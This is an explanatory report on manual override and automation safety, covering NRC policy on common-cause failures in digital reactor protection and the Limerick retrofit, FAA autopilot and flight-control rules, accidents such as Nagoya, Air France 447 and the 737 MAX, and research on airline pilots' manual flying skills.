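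### Why identical software undoes redundancy

Salem's breakers shared bad maintenance. Channels that run the same program share its defects, and the effect on a voting system is easy to calculate. Suppose each of four channels misses one demand in 100, independently of the others. A two-out-of-four system fails only if at least three channels miss the same demand:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

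Now suppose all four channels run a program with a defect that blocks the trip once in 10,000 demands. The probability of failure rises to about 0.0001, roughly 25 times its earlier value, and adding a fifth channel with the same program would hardly change it. The factor β represents the same effect for hardware.

Like the IEC, the NRC considers most digital systems too complex to test fully. Redundant divisions are vulnerable if they have identical software, identical requirements or hidden links between them. A shared defect may also start a function when it isn't needed. For example, opening relief valves at the wrong moment would release coolant.

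Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, told the NRC's commissioners that there was too little experience to quantify the probability of a common-cause failure. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore not let applicants calculate a lower probability on the basis of good design. Applicants could instead assume a pessimistic probability and calculate how much the risk to the plant would rise. This is stricter than the practice for machinery, where IEC 61508 lets engineers neglect systematic failures once they have met its other requirements.

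### The four-point policy

The NRC's commissioners set a policy on shared digital failures in 1993 and approved a revision in May 2023. The text appears in Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, and its four points amount to this:

1. The applicant must assess the defences of the whole plant with the new digital system installed, in as much depth as the risk warrants.
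2. The applicant must analyse each postulated shared failure, using realistic calculations, an approach based on risk estimates, or both.
3. The applicant must show that each failure is reasonably prevented, mitigated or not significant for risk. If a failure is significant and other measures are not shown to be adequate, the plant needs a diverse means of coping with it.
4. The main control room must have displays and controls, independent and diverse from the digital system, that let operators start critical safety functions manually. The applicant may propose a different approach if the plant's design is comparably safe.

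The diverse means in Point 3 may perform a different function from the one that failed. For instance, injecting boron can shut down a reactor whose rods are stuck. The diverse means may be automatic or manual, and it need not be safety-related if its quality is good enough. A manual action counts as a diverse means only if operators can complete it in time.

For today's reactors, the critical functions in Point 4 are controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, isolating the containment building, and keeping it intact. The controls must work at system level, so that an operator can start emergency cooling without opening each valve separately.

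The commissioners added the permission to propose something else. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had asked for more flexibility in Point 4, and Dorman advised against it. The staff argued that without diverse controls, operators could not run the critical functions by hand after the digital system had failed. Under the staff's draft, applicants could only follow the usual process of requesting an exemption or an alternative case by case.

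Branch Technical Position 7-19 (Revision 9, May 2024) guides NRC staff in checking an application against the policy. Reviewers first look at how important the system is. A trip system always needs a detailed assessment, but a chiller that cools the control room may not, because plant staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the reactor down if necessary. The controls in Point 4 need not be safety-grade or hardwired, and Veil confirms that this part of the 1993 decision still applies. An applicant can therefore back up one computer with another if there is good reason to believe that the same defect will not affect both.

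British practice has favoured backups without computers. Sizewell B, the country's only operating pressurised water reactor, has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one that uses magnetic logic. When British regulators assessed the EPR, the design chosen for Hinkley Point C, they objected to its dependence on computer-based systems, and the designers added a non-computerised safety system. Such a backup cannot contain a software defect, which makes its independence much easier to demonstrate, but its hardware can still fail, as Salem's trip breakers did. It can also perform fewer functions and needs its own spare parts and skilled technicians.

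### Limerick's single digital system

On 2 January 2026 the NRC allowed Constellation, Limerick's owner, to replace several analogue safety systems with one digital protection system. Limerick is the first operating plant allowed to make this kind of retrofit, according to the NRC (2026). Owners have a financial reason to retrofit. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) gives illustrative figures in which a project costing $70 million to $120 million for two reactors saves more than $4 million a year.

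The new system combines the logic for reactor trips, emergency cooling and the isolation valves. A separate diverse protection system runs on a control platform from another manufacturer. Both send their commands to pumps and valves through small electronic units called component interface modules, which give the diverse system's commands the highest priority. The diverse system can therefore still act if the new system gives no command or a wrong one.

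| Function | If the main software fails | If all the interface modules fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | Hardwired buttons in the control room | The same buttons, which do not use the modules |
| Emergency cooling and isolation | The diverse system, automatically or by hand | Existing manual procedures, partly outside the control room |

The NRC reviewed what would happen if the main software failed completely during each accident that the plant must be able to withstand. The analysis found that when operators are needed, they would have at least 10 minutes before they had to act. Constellation also examined ten cases in which the software starts something by mistake, all of which require some manual action. The touch-screen controls for emergency cooling depend on the main software, so the NRC does not count them as diverse. Operators would use the diverse system's controls instead.

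Operators at Limerick can also scram the reactor by turning its mode switch. During the review, NRC staff asked whether the switch now depended on the new software. Constellation replied that it had always been a non-diverse backup to the manual controls.

Both digital systems rely on the interface modules, so a hidden defect that disabled all the modules would prevent operators in the control room from starting emergency cooling through either system. Constellation argued that the modules were simple and had no such defect. NRC staff did not agree that they were simple and reviewed them as complex devices. Simulations in 2015 and 2025 had tested the modules' logic extensively, but the staff found inputs that the tests had left out. Nobody had tested the finished chip with unexpected inputs either, although a verification tool had checked that the circuit matched the simulated logic.

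The staff concluded that the tests had made a shared failure much less likely. They also considered the alarms that would report failed modules and the operators' ability to respond under existing procedures. Together, these led them to find that Limerick satisfied Point 4, even though some of the actions take place outside the main control room. The decision seems reasonable for such an unlikely failure, but it makes people the last defence when neither digital system can start the cooling.

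After approval, Constellation still had to complete the factory acceptance test, and a licence condition requires it to finish seismic, environmental and electromagnetic testing before restarting each reactor with the new system.

### Plants that credit no human action

In March 2026 the NRC published an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors, eCFR's *Part 53—Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). They include a class of plant called a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". To qualify under eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), a design must meet five criteria:

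- It meets the safety limits without relying on human action to mitigate an event.
- The risk assessment reaches the same result.
- The division of tasks between people and machines leaves no safety function dependent on a credited human action.
- The plant responds using only features that no credible human error can disable, and no equipment failure would credibly force people to take over by hand.
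- Defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, requires no important human action.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. Designers have to consider people who do nothing as well as people who do the wrong thing, such as a technician who shuts a valve that should stay open. They can rely on inherent characteristics, such as a reaction that slows as the fuel heats up, or on engineered protection against human errors.

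An application for the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, contains a less ambitious claim. According to the NRC, the applicant states that passive safety features make operator action unnecessary for 72 hours in design-basis accidents, which a plant must be designed to withstand. Section 53.800 has no 72-hour limit and covers a wider range of events.

Self-reliant plants will still have operators, for whom Part 53 creates the category "generally licensed reactor operator". The NRC's 2024 proposal would have required these operators to be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they were working. Section 53.800 determines only whether the safety analysis may depend on people. It neither requires a manual shutdown control nor permits a plant to omit one.

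There are good reasons to stop depending on operators. They can be late, absent or mistaken, and the Salem analysis assumed they would fail to trip the reactor one time in ten. They can also make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically, and part of the core melted. Bainbridge also advised automating responses that people cannot make reliably, and a remote reactor with few staff may have no practical alternative to automation.

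The main objection is that a safety analysis covers only the failures analysts have thought of. On paper, Salem had two redundant breakers with fail-safe devices and did not need an operator to trip the reactor. Because of poor maintenance, the automatic trip failed, and operators had to trip the reactor with a manual switch. Passive features have fewer parts to maintain, but debris can still block a cooling duct, and someone has to notice.

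A plant can keep its manual controls without claiming credit for them in its safety analysis, and the trip switch is the strongest case for doing so. Pressing it unnecessarily usually causes only lost electricity production, while a working switch can make up for an unforeseen failure. A control that lets operators turn off emergency cooling is riskier, as Three Mile Island showed, and needs tighter limits on when they may use it.

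## Autopilot override and degraded flight-control laws

A pilot who disconnects an autopilot has to start flying the aircraft at once, so aviation rules cover the handover as well as the disconnect button. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets these rules for airliners and other large aeroplanes in Part 25 of its regulations. The European regulator, EASA, has a closely matching code.

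Much of what can go wrong involves two surfaces on the tail, the elevators and the horizontal stabiliser. Pilots raise or lower the nose from moment to moment with the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser. On most airliners the whole stabiliser can also tilt. Tilting it, known as trimming, holds the nose in position without constant pressure on the controls. The stabiliser moves slowly but is powerful, and if it tilts far enough the wrong way, the elevators cannot compensate.

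### Section 25.1329, clause by clause

A flight guidance system consists of the autopilot, the autothrust (which sets engine power) and the flight director (which displays steering cues). eCFR's *Flight guidance system* gives the current text of 14 CFR 25.1329, the rule for these systems.

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| (a) | Each pilot has quick disengagement controls, on the control wheel for the autopilot and on the thrust levers for the autothrust |
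| (b) | The manufacturer assesses what happens if the system fails to disengage on command |
| (c), (d) | Engaging the system, switching modes or sensors, or disengaging in normal conditions causes no more than a minor transient |
| (e) | Disengaging in rare or abnormal conditions causes no more than a significant transient |
| (f) | Controls for settings such as heading show their function and direction where confusion is possible |
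| (g) | The system causes no hazardous loads or deviations, even when faulty, if the pilot starts correcting within a reasonable time |
| (h) | The system guards against unsafe speeds |
| (i) | Displays show the current mode, armed modes and mode changes; the position of a switch does not count |
| (j), (k) | Disengaging the autopilot sets off a distinct visual and audible warning; disengaging the autothrust sets off a caution |
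| (l) | The autopilot creates no potential hazard when the crew overpower it |
| (m) | Pilots can move the thrust levers against the autothrust without excessive force or hazard |
| (n) | Definitions of the two kinds of transient |

A transient is a disturbance that neither the pilots' inputs nor the weather explains. A minor transient leaves safety margins largely intact. A significant one may cause non-fatal injuries, but pilots must be able to recover from it without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

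Paragraph (b) treats the autopilot's disengagement button as a safety function in its own right. The button can fail without the crew noticing, which is a latent failure like a faulty contact in a conveyor's emergency stop, and the manufacturer has to consider what the crew could do instead.

The FAA's advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes an acceptable design in which a pilot with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers can press the autopilot disengage button without looking for it or shifting grip. If the assessment shows that a second way to disengage is needed, the pilot might move the engagement switch to "off", push down a bar on the control panel or use the trim switch on the wheel. The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker, the nearest equivalent to cutting the power, as a way to disengage the autopilot.

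Pilots may also push or pull against the autopilot, for example to avoid another aircraft. The circular says the autopilot should disengage when they apply significant force. On some types, 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) at the column or wheel has proved suitable outside the approach. If the threshold were much lower, a pilot could disconnect the autopilot by bumping the column while getting into the seat. Below the threshold, the autopilot must not respond to a long, steady push by trimming the stabiliser against the pilot. A manufacturer may also build an autopilot that stays engaged when overpowered, provided this creates no hazard, even if the pilot suddenly releases the controls.

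The circular also covers an autopilot that is working correctly but has nearly run out of authority. If ice builds up on one wing, for instance, the autopilot may hold more and more opposite control while the aircraft flies level. When the autopilot disconnects, the aircraft rolls and surprises the crew. The FAA recommends an alert well before that point, a principle it calls "bark before bite".

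### Nagoya and the 2006 rewrite

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed while approaching Nagoya in Japan. NTSB (1994), a letter from the US accident investigation board, puts the number of survivors at 7 out of 271 people on board. Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) reconstructs the sequence:

1. The first officer, flying by hand, accidentally triggered the "go lever". This selected go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing, and increased the thrust.
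2. The crew engaged the autopilots with go-around mode still active, so the autopilots tried to climb.
3. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to descend. This moved the elevators but did not disconnect the autopilots.
4. The autopilots countered by trimming the stabiliser to its full nose-up position. No warning told the crew directly.
5. As the aircraft slowed, its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) increased. An automatic protection responded with more thrust, which pitched the nose up further.
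6. The captain took over and tried to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed.

In step 3, the pilot's override acted on the elevators, but it also strengthened the autopilot's response through the stabiliser. The manual warned that overriding the autopilot would not cancel its trim commands, but the Commission found the manual's descriptions unclear and concluded that the crew did not understand the function well enough.

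In 1993, after similar incidents, Airbus had recommended a software change that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls above 400 feet. Airbus had not classed the change as mandatory, and the aircraft that crashed did not have it. After the accident, the French authorities gave airlines 24 months to install it, while the FAA allowed 60 days. The Commission went further and recommended that pilots be able to overpower the autopilot safely at any height and in any phase of flight.

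The FAA's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2004) describes Nagoya as the main impetus for the agency's study of how crews interact with automation. But other events showed that it can also be dangerous for the autopilot to disconnect when a pilot overrides it. In 1996 the pilots of an American Airlines MD-11 applied manual inputs with the autopilot engaged. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went through pitch oscillations that the NTSB measured at between +2.78 and −0.5 g. In 1999 seven passengers died in an upset aboard a Falcon 900B business jet. According to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006), the upset followed a fault in the system that gives the controls their feel, and began when the pilot pulled back before disengaging the autopilot.

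An autopilot that resists the pilot can put the aircraft out of trim, and one that gives way suddenly can leave the pilot's full force acting on the elevators. The new rule therefore combines paragraph (l), on overpowering the autopilot, with limits on transients. The old section covered only the autopilot, and the revision applies to new designs and some design changes, according to the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006).

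Older aircraft could therefore keep their original behaviour. In December 2014, lightning struck a Saab 2000 near Shetland, and its crew pulled back on the controls without realising that the autopilot was still engaged and trimming nose-down. They recovered about 1,100 feet above the sea. According to the *G LGNO Safety Recommendation Document*, the FAA told the British investigators that it knew of no other large aeroplane type that lacked all three of these safeguards: disconnection by force, disconnection by the trim switch, and a cut-out that detects a pilot opposing the trim.

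### Normal, alternate and direct law

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. A control law is the program that turns the pilot's input into surface movements. The Airbus A330 has three primary and two secondary flight-control computers, and its control laws form a series of increasingly degraded modes.

| Law | What the sidestick commands | Protections | Examples of causes | What the crew see |
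|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A load factor in pitch (how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes over) and a rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack | No relevant failure | Green marks at the pitch and bank limits |
| Alternate 1 | As in normal law | Fewer; a stall warning replaces the angle-of-attack limit | A fault in the stabiliser or one elevator | A message that protections are lost; amber crosses replace the green marks |
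| Alternate 2 | Load factor in pitch; direct control of the roll surfaces | Fewer again | Airspeed readings that disagree | As in alternate 1 |
| Direct | The position of the control surfaces | None; the stall warning remains | Failure of all three primary computers | An instruction to trim by hand |

In normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if a pilot holds the sidestick fully back, but in alternate law the same action can stall it. The stick feels the same in both, so the crew have to learn of the change from the display.

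The computers change to a degraded law when their input data fail validity checks. For airspeed, they normally use the middle of three readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, they reject both and change to alternate 2. They also change to alternate 2 if the resulting airspeed drops by more than 30 knots in one second, because an aircraft in cruise does not slow down that quickly. This test catches simultaneous failures of all three sensors, which comparing the readings alone would miss.

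### Air France 447

That kind of failure occurred on 1 June 2009, when ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the forward-facing probes that measure airspeed, on an Air France A330 crossing the Atlantic. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the flight-control system reacted as designed by rejecting the air data, disconnecting the autopilot and autothrust, and changing to a law with fewer protections. All 228 people on board died.

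The step down to alternate law was correct, because angle-of-attack protection relies on air data and a computer enforcing it with false data could have pushed the nose down for no reason. The pilot who was not flying noticed the change within seconds, saying that they had lost the speeds and mentioning alternate law. Such pitot blockages usually clear within a minute or two, and holding the existing pitch and thrust until then would probably have been enough.

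Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up past 10 degrees, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. Several features made the situation harder to understand:

- The stabiliser kept trimming automatically in alternate law and moved far nose-up as the pilot pulled, which made it harder to lower the nose.
- The flight director's cues disappeared and came back by themselves, at times suggesting that the pilot should pull up.
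- Below 60 knots of measured airspeed, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning returned, so the right action appeared to cause the alarm.
- Angle of attack was not on the pilots' displays. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes this, and adds that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot referring to it.

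The airspeed readings became valid again, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law until it hit the water, a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The accident is strong evidence that naming the new mode is not enough. The crew had to work out what they could no longer rely on, in darkness and turbulence, with the captain just returning from a rest break. They also had little practice flying by hand at that altitude.

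### Limits that a pilot can push through

Airbus sets hard limits in normal law, so an A330 will not bank beyond 67 degrees however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the control wheel pushes back past about 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can overpower it. A 777 crew can also select direct mode with a switch on the overhead panel.

Hard limits help in an emergency because a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull fully back and get close to the wing's best climb without having to judge where the stall begins. The case for softer limits is that no designer can foresee every reason for exceeding them, and that the protection itself may be wrong.

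In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona froze at the same reading, so the computers rejected the correct reading from the third. As the aircraft climbed, the computers wrongly detected an approaching stall and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The captain levelled off by holding the stick back. The crew then restored ordinary handling by switching off air data units, which forced the computers into alternate law. This degraded mode served as the manual override, but the crew needed time and outside advice to find it. A labelled switch like the 777's is better for this situation, although it also lets a confused crew turn off protections that are working.

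### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Pilots of the 737 MAX, which is not fly-by-wire in this sense, could in principle overrule any automatic function. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the aircraft's new engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS trimmed the stabiliser nose-down when the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was too high. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, and could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming.

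A crew could respond to MCAS in three ways. The trim switches on the control wheel interrupted MCAS and could reverse its effect. Two cutout switches between the seats cut electrical power to the trim motor. A pilot could then turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel. Pulling back on the column had stopped a runaway trim motor on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS, which bypassed the column cutout.

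Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the uncommanded trim and begin countering it within four seconds. Its analysts therefore did not class a false activation as catastrophic, which made a design that depended on a single sensor acceptable. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

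In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and 189 people died. A day earlier, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, turned off electric trim with the cutout switches and landed safely. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also used the switches, but at high speed the air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. Electric trim came back on, MCAS acted again, and 157 people died. In both accidents, the false sensor reading also set off stall and airspeed warnings, which divided the pilots' attention.

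MCAS had moved the stabiliser against the pilot's elevator input, as the autopilot had at Nagoya. Section 25.1329(l) did not apply because it concerns the autopilot, and MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off. A rule that applied to any automatic trim function would have covered both cases.

Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required new software that compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now acts only once for each high-angle event, and a pilot can always counter it with the column alone. Pilots must also complete simulator training. A US law of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical functions without a command from the crew.

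### The 2024 limits on hidden failures

In August 2024 the FAA revised section 25.1309, the general safety rule for aircraft systems, and published the text and its reasons in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Failures with major effects must be "remote", those with hazardous effects "extremely remote", and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". In FAA guidance, these terms correspond to about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The last figure is the lower limit of the SIL 4 range for continuous operation. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

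Averages can conceal a problem with latent failures. Suppose that a part fails once in 100 million hours, and that its backup is already dead on one aircraft in ten. The average rate of catastrophe is:

10⁻⁸ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

With this design, one in ten aircraft is a single failure away from disaster on every flight, even though the design looks acceptable. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations allowed it to certify such a design.

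Under the new rule, manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise minimise how long they can stay hidden. They are exempt from this if the system meets the limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures even with the latent failure assumed present. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show three things:

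- further fault tolerance is impractical
- once one latent failure has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe is remote
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000

Suppose a backup has a hidden failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The probability that it has failed reaches the limit of 1 in 1,000 after 5,000 hours, so mechanics must inspect it at least every 5,000 hours. If the main part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, that interval is too long. The backup would be unavailable for an average of 0.05% of the time, giving a catastrophe rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit of 10⁻⁹. Inspecting the backup every 1,000 hours reduces the rate to 10⁻⁹. Manufacturers must now list the inspections needed to meet these limits as mandatory limitations, whereas earlier rules left the inspections to industry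 practice.

The FAA had proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure. Manufacturers and foreign regulators objected, and the agency moved this broader use of the limit into guidance as one way to comply. The adopted rule largely matches EASA's 2020 criteria. It applies to applicants for new type certificates, so it will take decades to reach most of the fleet.

### The amended section 25.671

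The same rulemaking revised section 25.671, on flight controls. An aircraft must be able to keep flying and land safely after any single failure in the flight-control system, and after any combination of failures not shown to be extremely improbable. Manufacturers must also assume that a control can jam at any position it normally reaches. Given such a jam, the combined probability of other failures that would prevent a safe landing must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

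If all engines fail, the crew must still be able to control the aircraft, flare for a runway landing or a ditching, and stop on the runway. A fully powered control system therefore generally needs an emergency power source, such as a battery or a small turbine driven by the airflow.

Two new paragraphs require the aircraft to indicate to the crew when the primary controls are close to the limit of their authority, and to alert them when it enters any mode that significantly changes or degrades its handling. The A330 over the Atlantic gave such an alert, so the second requirement would probably not have changed the outcome.

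FAA's *Control Systems* (2024), the accompanying guidance, also sets the pilot response times that manufacturers should assume. They should normally allow at least one second for recognition. Reaction then takes another second in manual flight, or three seconds if the autopilot is flying above 1,000 feet or one pilot has to hand over to the other. The minimum total for manual flight is two seconds, half of what Boeing had allowed for MCAS. The guidance requires manufacturers to identify the point of recognition, and a realistic estimate could be much longer than one second. Whether the total is safe depends on how honestly manufacturers estimate recognition time in a cockpit where many alarms are sounding.

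### Directives in 2025

When a fault appears in service, regulators issue an airworthiness directive, which owners must follow. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2025) concerns the A350. Hydraulic fluid had contaminated an electronic card in the module controlling an outboard aileron, one of the surfaces that roll the aircraft, and the crew lost control of that surface. The elevators and rudder use similar modules, and the FAA warned that the same fault could drive one of them to an uncommanded position. Airlines had to replace exposed elevator modules, in some cases before the next flight, and could no longer move modules from ailerons or spoilers to the elevators or rudder. The ban makes sense because a swap could carry hidden contamination from a less critical surface to a more critical one.

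A second case affected thousands of A320-family aircraft. In October 2025, one of them pitched down without a command. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, and in November EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected units before further flight. For most aircraft, this meant returning to an earlier version of the software. A step down to alternate or direct law protects an aircraft only if the computers detect a fault, and in this event the autopilot stayed engaged.

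## Rules and evidence on pilots' manual flying practice

Airline pilots who disconnect the autopilot, or lose it, need skills that they barely practice on an ordinary flight. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) reports that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of the flight, usually takeoff and landing. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that senior FAA officials have estimated that automation flies 90% of the time, but adds that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. If the estimate is right, a two-hour flight includes 12 minutes of manual flying, shared between two pilots. The proportion is probably much smaller on long flights, because landing takes about as long as it does on short ones.

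### Two kinds of skill

Flying by hand requires the hand-eye skill of scanning the instruments and moving the controls to match. It also requires the mental work of keeping track of where the aircraft is, remembering what comes next and noticing when an instrument is wrong.

These skills fade at different rates. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying and tested them four months later. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill, provided they had learned it well, but their recall of procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. US rules reflect the difference. A pilot carrying no passengers may fly by looking outside after almost two years without flying, but may fly on instruments only after a gap of no more than six months.

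Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly but mostly supervise the computer. Bainbridge's argument implies that supervising will not preserve their manual flying skill. But a pilot who checks each step the computer takes is still practising some of the mental work.

### What binds airlines and what only advises them

The binding US requirement is the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, a rule published in November 2013, with which airlines had to comply by 2019. Under section 121.423 and related parts of the regulations, pilots must practise these manoeuvres by hand:

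- slow flight
- flight without reliable airspeed readings, the situation that the crew of Air France 447 faced
- an instrument departure and arrival
- recovery from an upset, such as an extreme bank
- recovery from a stall
- recovery from a bounced landing

Pilots perform these exercises in a simulator. The FAA only gives advice about hand flying on ordinary flights. Its first safety alert on the subject, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), followed an analysis that found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when the workload is low. A second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), encouraged pilots to hand-fly entire departures and arrivals at least periodically, and perhaps whole flights. It advised airlines against blanket rules such as "never at night", and against quotas such as ten hours a month unless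 scientific evidence supports them.

The 2022 circular repeats most of this advice. It has no legal force of its own, but it describes an acceptable way to meet the binding training rules. It states that every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft manually, without specifying how much practice that takes.

European advice is more cautious than the FAA's. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, a bulletin revised in June 2025, encourages hand flying in training and, "when feasible", in service. EASA notes that the FAA's circular allows for extensive manual flight in normal operations, but wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. The bulletin is not mandatory. Some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

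The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, has had standards for upset training since 2014. In 2019 the United States, Canada, Peru and Trinidad and Tobago pointed out that these standards omit many of the manoeuvres the FAA requires. Their proposal to ICAO, *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, asked it to study how dependent pilots had become on automation and whether new standards were needed. Halldale's *Training Highlights from ICAO A40* quotes an ICAO official as replying that the organisation was still deciding what to do.

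The four countries cited a finding that manual flying errors had caused or contributed to 92% of accidents related to flight path management between 2009 and 2016. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because these are all accidents in which somebody failed to control the aircraft's path, so manual errors are bound to be common among them. The figure also doesn't show whether those pilots had practised less than others.

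### The 2016 audit

Members of Congress asked for the audit after several accidents, including the 2013 Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco. In that crash, the crew had misunderstood the automation and let the airspeed fall. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines and the FAA offices that oversaw them. They found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether its 2013 alert had changed anything.

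Only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew in them. None of the nine specified in its initial simulator programme how much time pilots had to spend flying manually. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most candidates turn on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of an error while being graded.

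The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop standards to determine whether pilots get enough training to maintain and demonstrate manual flying skills. The FAA agreed, but cited its 2013 training rule as the answer. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule's new exercises would be enough, and left the recommendation open. The FAA rejected a related proposal to base monitoring training on metrics, and offered to define pilots' monitoring duties instead.

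The second safety alert followed in 2017, and it was again hard to find out how airlines had responded. In October 2020 the FAA (2020) announced plans to survey them because it had identified no other source of this information. Its justification for the survey cited the 2016 audit. A second notice, the FAA's *Survey of Industry’s Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2021), said that pilots would have fewer opportunities to practise in future. By then, more than five years after the audit, the agency was still seeking permission to run the survey. The survey was also a modest remedy, since it would collect anonymous answers about policies rather than measure anyone's flying.

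### What pilots retain

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots with an average of almost 18,000 hours of experience in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Each flew with a second pilot who carried out tasks on request but, unlike a real colleague, did not point out problems.

The first part tested hand-eye skill at three levels of automation. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot on, 11 when they steered by hand with the flight director's cues and automatic thrust, and 7 when they used neither the autopilot nor the flight director. These differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with everything off, so the skill had lasted well with little use.

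During missed approaches, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with partial automation (the flight director and automatic thrust), but only 2 of 32 with none. The researchers suggest that the pressure of this phase may have overwhelmed the pilots. From the arrivals, the researchers had also suspected that pilots might not fully understand how automatic thrust behaves without the autopilot.

In the second part, pilots had to navigate by radio beacons without the computer that normally stores the route and draws it on a map. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how the equipment worked. But seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where they should have abandoned the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart and said it aloud, but then failed to begin descending to it. Only one pilot made no significant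 error. None had been practising this kind of navigation. Casner told Inside Science that keeping an up-to-date mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Failure | Pilots who mentioned a problem | Pilots who checked other instruments | Consequence |
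|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots evidently found it easier to notice that something was wrong than to respond to it. In the airspeed failure, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust, and half the group set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others.

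About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that mental skills survive if pilots actively follow what the automation is doing. But the study tested 16 volunteers once, so the cause is uncertain. Years of inattention may have eroded the skill, or some people may be more distractible. The researchers also didn't know how well these pilots could navigate by beacon before they came to rely on the computer.

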